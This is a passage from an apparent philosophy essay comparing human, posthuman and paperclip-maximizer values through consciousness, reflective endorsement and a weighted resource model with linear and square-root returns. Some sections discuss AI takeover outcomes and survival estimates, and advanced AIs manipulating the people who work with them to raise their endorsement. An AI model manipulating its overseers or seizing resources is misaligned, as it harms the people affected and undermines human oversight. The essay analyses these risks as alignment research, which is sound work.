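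The paperclip maximizer would not be in the void, because we can easily understand what it is doing when it looks for steel. The strangest posthumans might be in the void if we could make no sense of their behaviour. So this approach can also put a posthuman farther from us than an AI. But the posthumans' own parents would presumably understand them and call them conscious, so Shanahan's claim depends on who is interpreting them. Many philosophers would also reject his premise. Thomas Nagel, whom Shanahan is opposing, thinks there are facts about experience, such as what it is like to be a bat, that no human language can express. If Nagel is right, the void could contain many minds whose experiences we will never know about.

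A single axis for consciousness may also combine things that can occur separately. Shanahan suggests in *The Space of Possible Minds* that we could build an AI that was conscious of its surroundings but had no emotions and could not suffer. If nothing ever felt good or bad to a maximizer of this kind, it would be conscious without having any valuable experiences.

### Whether the line is sharp

If consciousness is the dividing line, it matters whether there can be borderline cases. Intuitively, there can't. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* illustrates this intuition by noting that a dim light is still on, but then questions it. Similarly, *The Negative Semantic Argument* says that people can be only partly awake, but that being partly awake definitely feels like something.

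In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon turns this intuition into an argument. He claims that for any borderline case of a word, we can describe the case in a way that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, if we describe how much hair a man has left, anyone who understands "bald" will see why it is hard to say whether he is bald. But many philosophers think we can conceive of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience. If so, no description of a creature's brain could show us that it was borderline conscious, because we could always imagine the same brain with no experience. Simon concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases.

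Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp boundary. He rejects the sharp boundary because most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees. On one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to memory, speech and planning. Availability can be more or less wide, and it would be odd if a single extra connection made the difference between feeling nothing and feeling something. A threshold like the freezing point of water would create what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind. Schwitzgebel grants that information may often spread suddenly once it passes a threshold, but says that measurements of brain activity sometimes fall between the conscious and unconscious patterns.

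AIs might provide more of these cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* points out that a designer could make information available to some of a system's processes and not others, in any pattern. There would also have been generations between us and the unfeeling posthumans in our table. If each generation replaced a few more neurons, there might be no first generation that felt nothing.

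We still can't imagine what a borderline experience would be like. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests we should expect this, because imagining an experience from the inside means having something like it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would be only borderline successful. People in the nineteenth century thought nothing could be partly alive, because they believed in a vital force that a thing either had or lacked, but we now accept viruses as borderline cases of life.

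In the book under review, the philosopher Michael Tye avoids borderline cases of consciousness by supposing that even the smallest particles have a basic kind of consciousness. This form of panpsychism would mean that a universe of paperclips contained consciousness, though Tye denies that rocks are conscious as wholes. He thinks that consciousness passes from particles to a larger system only when their arrangement represents something in a way that is ready to guide action. The reviewer replies that being ready to guide action is also a matter of degree, so there would still be borderline cases.

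Whether consciousness has a vague boundary is a separate question from whether it comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel's borderline cases are like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and they don't give us a scale for saying that one creature is twice as conscious as another. A sharp boundary would not rule out such a scale either, since creatures that are definitely conscious could still be conscious to different degrees.

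Illusionists deny that the line exists as most people picture it. They hold that phenomenal consciousness, a private inner glow, only seems to exist. If they are right, neither we nor the unfeeling maximizer have it. Schwitzgebel replies that pain must still differ in some ordinary psychological way from the unnoticed adjustments that keep you upright, and that we can ask whether the boundary between them is sharp. He suggests choosing whichever property is most useful to science. But a property that helps predict behaviour may not be a good guide to whose suffering matters.

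As Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*, the AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that we study the similarities and differences between systems instead of dividing the world into minds and non-minds. Sloman thought the space of possible minds contained many discontinuities. If the same is true of consciousness, our table needs more than two rows.

### Expert opinion on AI consciousness

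Most experts doubt that current AIs are conscious, but many think future ones could be. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports two surveys. In one, 247 people recruited through consciousness conferences in 2025 chose which groups have at least some conscious members, without a "don't know" option. Current AI systems were chosen by 6% and future ones by 39%. In the other, 67 specialists gave a median estimate of 90% that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle, and 50% that one will exist by 2050. A larger survey, covered in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that such systems existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

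In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, Berg (2025) argues that people can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. In a 2026 article in Nature, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. On that definition, anything an experiment finds an AI doing counts as intelligence, so no experiment could provide evidence of consciousness.

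*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) traces much of the disagreement to different views about which level of a system's organisation consciousness depends on. It distinguishes five levels, including outward behaviour, computation and the workings of a living body. Its model calculates an overall probability by averaging across the levels, weighting each by how likely it is to be the one that matters.

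A simplified version with two levels shows how much the weights matter. Suppose you are 90% sure that a language model has the right kind of computation, but 1% sure that it has the right kind of bodily organisation. If you think there is an 80% chance that computation is what matters and a 20% chance that bodily organisation is, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 72%. If you lower the chance for computation to 10%, the result falls to about 10%, even though your beliefs about the model are the same. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrations for current language models range from below 1% to roughly 80%. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an estimate of the true probability.

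The same uncertainty applies to posthumans who have moved onto chips, even though their ancestors were human. In the book draft *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel expects people to build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AIs before anyone knows whether they are conscious. We may therefore have to choose between successors without knowing which row of the table they belong in.

### Why experience should be the test

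Even if we could detect consciousness perfectly, we would still need an argument for making it the dividing line. The simplest comes from hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are good or bad in themselves. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* notes that hedonic utilitarians require a capacity for conscious experience before a being's interests count, but that some people extend moral status to plants or to patients who will never regain consciousness. Fleming suggests that moral status may depend on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep themselves going. By that test, posthumans running on chips might be excluded even if they had feelings.

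On another group of views, desires are enough. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes how Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, puts more emphasis on whether an AI has preferences and interests than on whether it is conscious. If a life goes well when desires are satisfied, the unfeeling maximizer could have an excellent life. A commenter on Shulman's views objects that a short program can be interpreted as wanting to print prime numbers, yet switching it off doesn't seem wrong. Someone who thinks that desires matter could answer that the program is too simple to have any, but would then need to say how complex an agent must be to have them, which may be as hard as saying where consciousness begins.

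Hedonism is also a poor summary of what people care about. In our table of four futures, the humans preferred rich conscious lives to endless bliss, and the posthuman preferred the bliss. If the bliss were intense enough, a hedonist would side with the posthuman. Measuring every future by its pleasure would therefore mean using the posthuman's values instead of ours. A broader idea of valuable experience that included love, variety and real discovery would fit humans better, but only because we had put more of our values into it.

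Whether a paperclip maximizer feels anything may be a fact that does not depend on anyone's values. The maximizer could learn that fact and give it no weight, just as we could learn how many paperclips exist without caring whether there were more.

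## Endorsement on reflection: would each side approve of the other?

Learning can change what people care about. A man who sees how pigs live on a factory farm may stop eating bacon, and a woman who moves abroad may come to love food that once disgusted her. So we could compare the values two sides would reach after reflection instead of the ones they have now. On this proposal, two value systems are close if people on each side, after a process of reflection they accept, would approve of a future guided by the values the other side would reach.

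We can put a number on approval by applying value retained to values on reflection. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> be the utility function that A's side would have after reflecting, *a* the attainable future it would then like most, and *b* the one that B's side would like most. Then

A's endorsement of B = *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) / *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*)

B's endorsement of A is *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) / *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*). In the table of four futures, humans rated endless bliss 3 out of 10, so the posthuman's favourite future retained 30% of the value. Suppose people who had felt the bliss and thought about it for years would rate it 9 and still rate rich lives 10. Our endorsement of the posthuman would then be 90%. If reflection left the posthuman's ratings as they were, its endorsement of us would be only 30%.

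The two numbers can differ even more when one side is tolerant and the other exclusive. Mara's people think any freely chosen life is worthwhile, while Nils's people think only a life of worship is. In Mara's ideal future, one person in ten chooses to worship, so Nils's people find 10% of the value they want. In Nils's ideal future, everyone worships, and 60% do so willingly because they grew up with it, so Mara's people find 60%. The tolerant side can also give the lower number. If Nils's people used threats to make everyone worship, Mara's people would find no value in the result, while Nils's people would still find 10% in Mara's future.

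We could combine the numbers by averaging them or by taking the lower one. Suppose two other peoples each find 25% of what they want in the other's ideal future. They are farther apart than Mara's people and Nils's if we average (25% against 35%), but closer if we take the lower number (25% against 10%). Someone deciding whether to let another group run the future needs only her own side's number, while two groups that have to bargain need both.

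### What reflection should correct

Philosophers have long used imagined reflection to define what is good for a person. Dale Dorsey describes a common version, in which what is good for me depends on what I would want if I had full information or full experience. We can picture that better-informed self as an ideal advisor.

Some of the advisor's corrections are simple. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Other corrections involve a choice. A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She needs to give up one of these preferences, and she may not be able to work out which by learning more about the cities. Carlsmith thinks much of the appeal of ideal advisors comes from cases like the puppy, while most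 of the difficulty comes from cases like the traveller's.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in one sense he wants box B. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the person he hopes to become would be horrified by the plan. The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. People might not agree on much, even then. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might reject being turned into paperclips but disagree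 about other things.

Yudkowsky also defines a distance, but between a person and her own reflective self. The distance is short if she would readily agree with her reflective wishes once someone explained them. It is medium if she would need long education and argument before they seemed obvious, and long if she would find them incomprehensible. He calls these definitions ad hoc. They also depend partly on circumstances. In one example, he counts Fred's wish to spare Steve as a medium distance away, but says we would probably call it short if people routinely edited their own minds.

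Yudkowsky wants our distant future selves to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if we expected to approve of the posthumans' future only after changing beyond recognition, we would have a reason to keep that future possible and a much weaker reason to bring it about.

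### Values we may already have

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that some posthuman values may already be ours. He draws on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some kinds of posthuman life may pass this test even though we lack the senses and intellect to appreciate them. If so, they are values for us now because of our current dispositions, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea.

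Lewis's theory helps when posthumans most want an experience that no human has had. The experience may change a human who tries it, but under the theory her judgment of it can still count as ours, as long as she changed by getting to know the experience and thinking clearly about it.

Hughes and Bostrom (2007), in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, replied in separate letters to the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Agar had observed that dogs have a better sense of smell than we do without our having to adopt their values, and he saw no more reason to adopt the values of posthumans with superior minds. Bostrom agreed that we needn't defer to just any posthuman, since one might be brilliant but morally corrupt. He claimed that our own values already call for posthuman capacities. For example, most people want to avoid fatal diseases, even at seventy, and eliminating such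 diseases would raise life expectancy to about a thousand years.

In the other letter, James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asked whether it would be acceptable for posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans, or for anyone. This case is harder because many people would reject such posthumans however long they reflected, so Bostrom's argument supports approving of some strange descendants but not others.

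Approval also depends on how the new values come about. Bostrom recommends exploring posthuman life carefully and in small steps, because we may not know which parts of ourselves we would give up until we understand the options better. He also says it would be wrong to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with six billion very similar people. We would reject the way these replacements came about but might accept the way posthumans did, even though the replacements' values would be closer to ours.

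The paperclip maximizer fails on both counts. Nobody seems disposed to want only paperclips after learning more about them, and the maximizer would take over without asking. If its designers had fixed its goal in its program, reflection would help it find better ways to make paperclips but wouldn't bring its goal closer to ours. Its endorsement of us would be slightly above zero, because our ideal future would presumably contain a few paperclips.

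### One person, several endpoints

People don't keep their goals in a fixed place, so what they would want on reflection may depend on how they reflect. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss and regularly convinces its users that nothing is better. A woman who cares about more than pleasure learns that a few sessions would convince her too. The sessions might show her how good the experience is, or they might give her an addiction that she would then approve of. He also imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without any false statements or bad logic. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it should be part of her reflection.

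The order of experiences could also matter. Someone who read the novel and then spent a year nursing the sick might settle on different values from someone who did the same things in the opposite order.

People also disagree about how to reflect. Many philosophers adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, but they give different weight to simple principles and to strong intuitions. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a method. Giving everyone full information would remove factual mistakes, but it wouldn't tell the traveller which preference to drop. Letting each person use the method she favours now would mean she could never be wrong about how to reflect, and she may be torn between several methods. We could instead use the method she would favour after reflecting, but we would already need a method of reflection to find out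 which one that is. Nor is a method justified just because people approve of it after using it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might say the brainwashing showed her the truth.

Full information could also turn a person into something she would not recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being would rather have intricate machines that bounce light around than a world of happy puppies, and it can't explain why in terms he could understand. He doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

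If reflection has several possible endpoints, endorsement is a range. Suppose half of the methods we would accept lead us to rate bliss 9, and half lead us to rate it 2. Our endorsement of the posthuman is then 90% or 20%, and the average of 55% doesn't describe any of our possible reflective selves. But the paperclip maximizer may score close to zero under every method. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible reflective selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could. So we might be confident that the posthuman is closer to us than the maximizer is, without knowing how close.

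AIs may also reflect in their own way. In an essay about philosophy and AI alignment, Carlsmith suggests that how we extend concepts to new cases, such as deciding whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, may be as peculiar to humans as the concepts are. So an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might also refine it through a slightly odd kind of reasoning, which he calls "schmilosophy". When two philosophers disagree about an unusual case, we often can't tell whether they started with different concepts or reasoned differently from the same one. An AI that agreed with us on every familiar question might therefore come to disagree with us just by reflecting.

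Carlsmith is especially concerned about the concept of manipulation, since advanced AIs will probably be able to manipulate the people who work with them. This is a problem for measuring endorsement, because an AI could get us to endorse it more by changing us instead of its plans. Whether that increase would be valid depends on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and an AI might draw that line differently than we do.

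### Eccentrics who make no mistakes

Even if each agent's reflection had only one endpoint, different agents might reach different ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as we do, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a milder pain on Wednesday. Most people think he is irrational, but the philosopher Sharon Street has defended him.

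Street is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that, if there are truths about what we ought to do or value, they depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, your reasons depend on the values you start with, so someone who held bizarre values with perfect consistency would be making no mistake. Philosophers call such people ideally coherent eccentrics. One example is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and has no conflicting desires.

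Street imagines the Tuesday man remaining calm through his pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, replies that if he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, he is only avoiding suffering like everyone else. It proposes a test in which the man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, the post argues, he is as irrational as he first seemed.

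His choice matters more for measuring distance than whether we call him irrational. If he chooses Wednesday, his values were close to ours all along, and only his unusual reaction to pain made them look strange. If he still chooses Tuesday after any amount of thought, reflection has not brought his values closer to ours. The distance is also asymmetric. He would be happy with a future in which nobody suffered on any day of the week, but we would be appalled if he applied his rule to everyone and all dentists worked without anaesthetic on Tuesdays.

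Some constructivists think reflection can do more than this. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that certain moral conclusions hold from the point of view of every agent that acts for reasons. If she is right and the paperclip maximizer is such an agent, perfect reflection would lead it to respect people. On Street's view, it could reflect forever and still want only paperclips. Anyone who measures distance by endorsement has to choose between these views or give a separate answer for each.

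### Similar people who end up apart

Less eccentric people may also fail to agree. Carlsmith uses "extremely non-convergent reflection" for the claim that any two agents whose desires and convictions differ slightly will, by default, end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection. He distinguishes this from value fragility, which is about how bad any remaining differences would be, and either claim could be true without the other.

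Wentworth's hill helps show why. Suppose two sisters start 3 units apart on freedom, the steep direction, and reflection brings them to within 0.1. Each would now lose only 0.1 points when the other gets her way, instead of 90, even though the hill is as steep as before. But if they are still 3 units apart on music, the gentle direction, after years of reflection, each loses little when the other gets her way.

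Carlsmith points out that if both claims are true, you should expect to be unhappy with almost anyone else's ideal future, including those of people much like you. Low endorsement between us and the posthumans would then not be unusual, because endorsement between you and your neighbour might be just as low.

### Fifty generations

Endorsement can also weaken over generations. Suppose each generation finds 95% of the value it wants in the future the next generation would choose, and these losses compound. Then the first generation finds only 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> of the value it wants in the future that would be chosen *n* generations later.

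| Generations later | Each step keeps 95% | Each step keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | almost nothing | 0.7% |

At 25 years per generation, fifty generations take us back to the time of Charlemagne.

The losses would roughly multiply if each generation lost interest in a random 5% of whatever was left of the first generation's concerns, and about 8% would survive fifty generations. But if each generation dropped a further 5% of the original concerns, nothing would be left after twenty. If old concerns sometimes came back, more than 8% might survive fifty generations. In the earlier case of the grandmother who cared only about unconscious culture, nothing was left after two steps.

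Endorsement cannot by itself sort value systems into kinds in any of these cases. If A is the same kind as B, and B is the same kind as C, then A must be the same kind as C. Suppose two generations count as having the same kind of values when endorsement is at least 50%, and 95% is kept at each step. Endorsement between generations ten steps apart is then 60%, so the first generation counts as the same kind as the one ten generations later, which counts as the same kind as the one ten generations after that. But endorsement between the first and last of these is 36%, so they do not count as the same kind.

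We could avoid this by saying that everyone along a chain of approved steps is of the same kind. But then anyone a long enough chain could reach would be of our kind, including a society that had acquired a faint liking for paperclips and then, over thousands of years, contentedly stopped valuing anything else.

### Whether approved steps preserve anything

Someone who prefers the posthumans to the maximizer may reply that approved steps preserve something even when the values change, because each generation understood what it was changing and could have refused. Parfit (1976) took a similar view of persons in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness rather than identity, and that these relations, unlike identity, come in degrees. You may share few memories or aims with yourself at eighty, but many overlapping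 ones will link you to that person through the years between.

We can test this reply by comparing two societies with identical posthuman values. One reached them by steps that each generation approved, while conquerors forced them on the other. Most people would prefer the first history, so approval does seem to matter. But the distance between their values is zero, and the societies differ only in how their ancestors were treated.

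The contented paperclip society is another test case. If approved steps preserved everything important, we should be as happy with that society as with any other our descendants might reach through such steps, but few people would be. A defender might say that proper reflection includes looking ahead, so the first generation would have refused the first step if it had seen where the chain led. That is plausible, but then the first generation is judging the destination directly, and the approval of later generations adds nothing.

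Unlike identity, Parfit's relation can hold between one person and two successors. Similarly, a community might split and reach two different futures through approved steps, with the people in each future finding the other worthless. If Hanson is right that past values changed mostly without reflection, no chain of approved steps connects us to the Romans, though one might connect us to very strange posthumans.

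A series of approved steps is more useful when nobody can foresee where it will lead, because each generation may learn things its parents could not have understood. Carlsmith imagines ghostly copies of himself that have unlimited time to explore, build a civilization and report back on what they value. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to them, but he would trust them less as they became harder to understand. Eventually, deciding whether they had gone wrong would be more like making a choice than discovering a fact. He doesn't think anyone is bound by what their reflective self would want. When a friend worried that his own reflective self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it. If he is right, whether we endorse the strangest posthumans is partly a decision we haven't made yet, so there may be no quantity to measure.

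## Paperclip maximizers and strange posthumans: one continuum or two categories?

Even if we haven't decided what to think of the strangest posthumans, we can ask whether they differ from a paperclip maximizer only in how far they have changed. Hanson thinks small steps could take our descendants almost anywhere, which suggests a continuum. Yudkowsky expects a sharp drop from strange but welcome beings to almost nothing of worth. In a simple model, both can be right about the same series of agents.

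### A chain from us to paperclips

Suppose an agent controls all the resources within reach. It can use them for paperclips or for human goods, meaning whatever we would want after reflection. It weights paperclips by *w* and human goods by 1 − *w*. At *w* = 0 it shares our values exactly, and at *w* = 1 it is a paperclip maximizer. Raising *w* by a thousandth at a time turns the first agent into the second in a thousand small steps.

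Suppose first that value is linear in resources, so that twice the resources produce twice the value. An agent that spends a share *x* on human goods gets

(1 − *w*)*x* + *w*(1 − *x*)

When *w* is below 0.5, the agent gets more value from each unit of resources by spending it on human goods, so it spends everything on them. When *w* is above 0.5, it spends everything on paperclips. The agent's values change smoothly along the chain, but the value retained, judged by our standard, drops from 100% to zero at the halfway point.

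The distance between goals hardly changes there. If the possible outcomes are a universe of human goods, a universe of paperclips and a universe of bare rock, the Pearson distance from us is 0.48 for the agent with *w* = 0.49, 0.51 for the agent with *w* = 0.51 and 0.87 for the maximizer. The first agent rates the universe of human goods at 0.51 and the universe of paperclips at 0.49, and the second does the reverse. Each would therefore get 96% of the value it wants from the other's ideal future, but we would lose everything in the second agent's.

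Now suppose that returns diminish. If value grows as the square root of resources, it takes four times the resources to double the value, and the agent maximizes

(1 − *w*)√*x* + *w*√(1 − *x*)

At the best split, the agent gains nothing by shifting a little more to either side, so (1 − *w*)/√*x* = *w*/√(1 − *x*). Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (1 − *w*)² / ((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

At *w* = 0.9, human goods get about 1.2% of the resources. The first resources spent on them do the most good, so this small share yields √0.012, or about 11%, of the attainable human value.

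| Weight on paperclips | Share for human goods, linear returns | Share for human goods, square root | Human value retained, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.49 | 100% | 52% | 72% |
| 0.51 | 0% | 48% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 31% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

We can see why by plotting human value against paperclip value for everything the agent could do. With linear returns, the best combinations lie on a straight line, and the agent switches from one end to the other when the relative weight it gives the two values crosses a threshold set by the line's slope. With square-root returns, the best combinations lie on a quarter circle, and the agent's preferred point moves continuously along it as the weights change.

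There are also cases in between. If value grows as resources to the power 0.9, going from *w* = 0.45 to *w* = 0.55 cuts the value retained from 89% to 15%, compared with a fall from 77% to 63% with square roots. The drop gets steeper as the exponent approaches 1, where it becomes a jump, so we can't say whether value falls abruptly along the chain until we know how fast returns diminish.

Even the position of the cliff depends on our units. If we halve the unit of paperclip value, so that each tonne of steel yields two units instead of one, the cliff moves to *w* = 1/3. This relabels the agents without changing them.

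### The agent's returns and ours

This calculation assumed square-root returns for both the agent and us. The agent's returns determine how much it spends on human goods, and ours determine how much that spending is worth to us. If the agent's returns followed a square root but ours were linear, the agent with *w* = 0.9 would still spend 1.2% on human goods, but we would retain 1.2% of the value instead of 11%.

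Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a study of how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, estimates that we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so 1.2% is 240 million galaxies. On a linear view of value, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On a bounded view, where value has a ceiling, 240 million galaxies might be nearly as good as all of them.

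But Forethought argues that most bounded views are about as demanding as linear ones. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which is far larger than the part we can reach, our contribution covers only a tiny stretch of a smooth curve, which is almost straight. Suppose the rest of the universe contains a million units of value and we can add one. The second half of our unit raises the square root of the total by almost as much as the first half. For the same reason, an agent that cared about the total number of paperclips in the universe might have diminishing returns and still behave as if its returns were constant.

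A small share of resources could matter a great deal to the people alive now. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people alive only as uploads, minds running on computers, might take a trillionth. In the square-root model, an agent would spend a billionth on human goods if it gave them a weight of about 1 in 32,000. That future would retain only 0.003% of the attainable value, yet everyone might survive. The notes add that a very weak motive might not save most people if the AI were impatient, for example if a month's delay made it lose much more than a millionth of what it wanted.

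### Heaps and twilight

If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap. If that were always true, you could go on until a single grain was a heap. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Some think one particular grain makes the difference, though nobody can know which. Others think some piles are borderline cases, or that "this is a heap" gradually becomes less true. Few conclude that there is no difference between a heap and a grain.

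The argument from small changes in values has the same form. If putting a thousandth more weight on paperclips never changes what kind of agent something is, then a paperclip maximizer is the same kind of agent as us. But the same reasoning, starting from the maximizer and removing a thousandth at a time, implies that we are paperclip maximizers. Hanson's opponents can therefore accept that an unbroken chain of small changes connects us to the maximizer and still believe in two categories.

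With linear returns, the chain contains what Adler called a superficial difference in kind. Agents above the threshold of 0.5 fill the universe with paperclips and agents below it don't, and their positions relative to the threshold explain why. With square-root returns, there is no such sharp change in the middle. There is a boundary at the far end, because only the agent with *w* = 1 gives human goods no weight. But an agent with *w* = 0.999 would leave us just 0.1% of the attainable value, so crossing that boundary makes little difference to what happens.

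Day and night also shade into each other. People in the tropics can still plan their lives around the two categories, because it usually gets dark less than half an hour after sunset. At the poles, twilight lasts for weeks, so it is often hard to say whether it is day or night. Similarly, the categories of human and alien values are useful only if most of the successors we might realistically have fall clearly into one or the other.

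### Caring in the wrong way

Every agent on the chain except the last gives some weight to exactly what we want, which may make the middle of the chain look safer than it is. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI with partly human values is not the same as an AI that has our full values at a low weight.

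Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few ways of caring about people a little would give us a good future, and they illustrate this with scenarios they don't present as predictions. An AI might devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", but grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might hold people to the morality of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also interfere. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit us, just as many people who want to preserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

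So we can get from our values to something worthless either by shrinking the weight on human goods or by corrupting their content. How quickly corruption reduces a future's value depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Forethought considers a model that multiplies independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.5 on all of them is worth 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. One that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth is worth nothing. If we averaged the factors instead, those two futures would be worth 50% and 80%.

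An agent can also do damage even if it values everything we value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model an AI that always prefers more of each thing we care about but trades them off differently than we do. They prove that every outcome on the frontier, where getting more of one thing means giving up some of another, is the top choice of some such AI, however bad it is by our standards. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One such AI would buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, giving up satisfaction completely.

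The shape of the frontier matters here too. Suppose we value 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are amounts of two goods, and the AI values *a* + 2*b*. If *a* + *b* can't exceed 1, the AI produces only *b*, and we retain 50% of the attainable value. If instead *a*² + *b*² can't exceed 1, the frontier is round, the AI produces some of both, and we retain 80%.

Cross and colleagues prove that these agents are possible, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They also show that testing an AI on sample situations can't rule out the worst cases. For example, an AI might agree with us about three of a railway junction's four settings but give its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Ratings that nearly matched ours on every possible outcome would rule those cases out, as we saw with sound distances. But a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*,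 notes that a change confined to one small region can break this condition, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could guarantee it in practice.

### Are humans paperclippers to one another?

None of these results is specifically about machines. The case for value fragility covers small differences between people too, and Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether this makes most humans paperclippers relative to each other. (His "atheism" is a refusal to trust anything outside oneself with great power.)

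He borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track and then separate. Most of them agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. People with nearly identical views could diverge too. Utilitarians might split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each group might see the others' universe as a waste. Egoists could diverge even if they had the same character, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

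The usual reasons for expecting AIs' values to go wrong may also apply to humans. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way. Soares says that the first AI minds will be messy collections of parts, and that their eventual aims will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith points out that both claims seem true of people too. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead you to trust only your present self to run the universe, since even a book or a love affair might slightly change your future self's values.

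Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. But anyone who wants to condemn AI values without condemning most human ones needs further assumptions about how people would behave:

- Most people would reach similar values if they reflected.
- Reflection would not send similar people down different paths for arbitrary reasons.
- Selfish aims would fade on reflection, or people would satisfy them and turn to other things.

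He thinks the first is a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence, and that the others are also substantive claims about people. The third affects the outcome in the mixture model. Suppose Bob gives his family a weight of 0.6 and everyone else 0.4. With linear returns, he would spend the whole universe on his family. If one solar system could give his family everything it wanted, he would spend the rest of the universe on other people. But if this makes Bob safe, Carlsmith asks, couldn't developers build AIs whose selfish or strange desires can be satisfied in the same way? The line would then separate agents whose odd desires are easy to satisfy from those whose odd desires are limitless, with some humans and some AIs on each side.

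One possible answer is that, as Carlsmith acknowledges in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. This may well be true, but it is a claim about degree. To establish a sharp break between humans and AIs, we would also have to show that the damage becomes severe somewhere in the gap between them. Carlsmith exempts goals that put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right" from value fragility in the same essay. That exception covers the mixed agents in our square-root model, though with linear returns even a weight of 0.49 on human goods would leave us nothing.

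### What biology might hold in place

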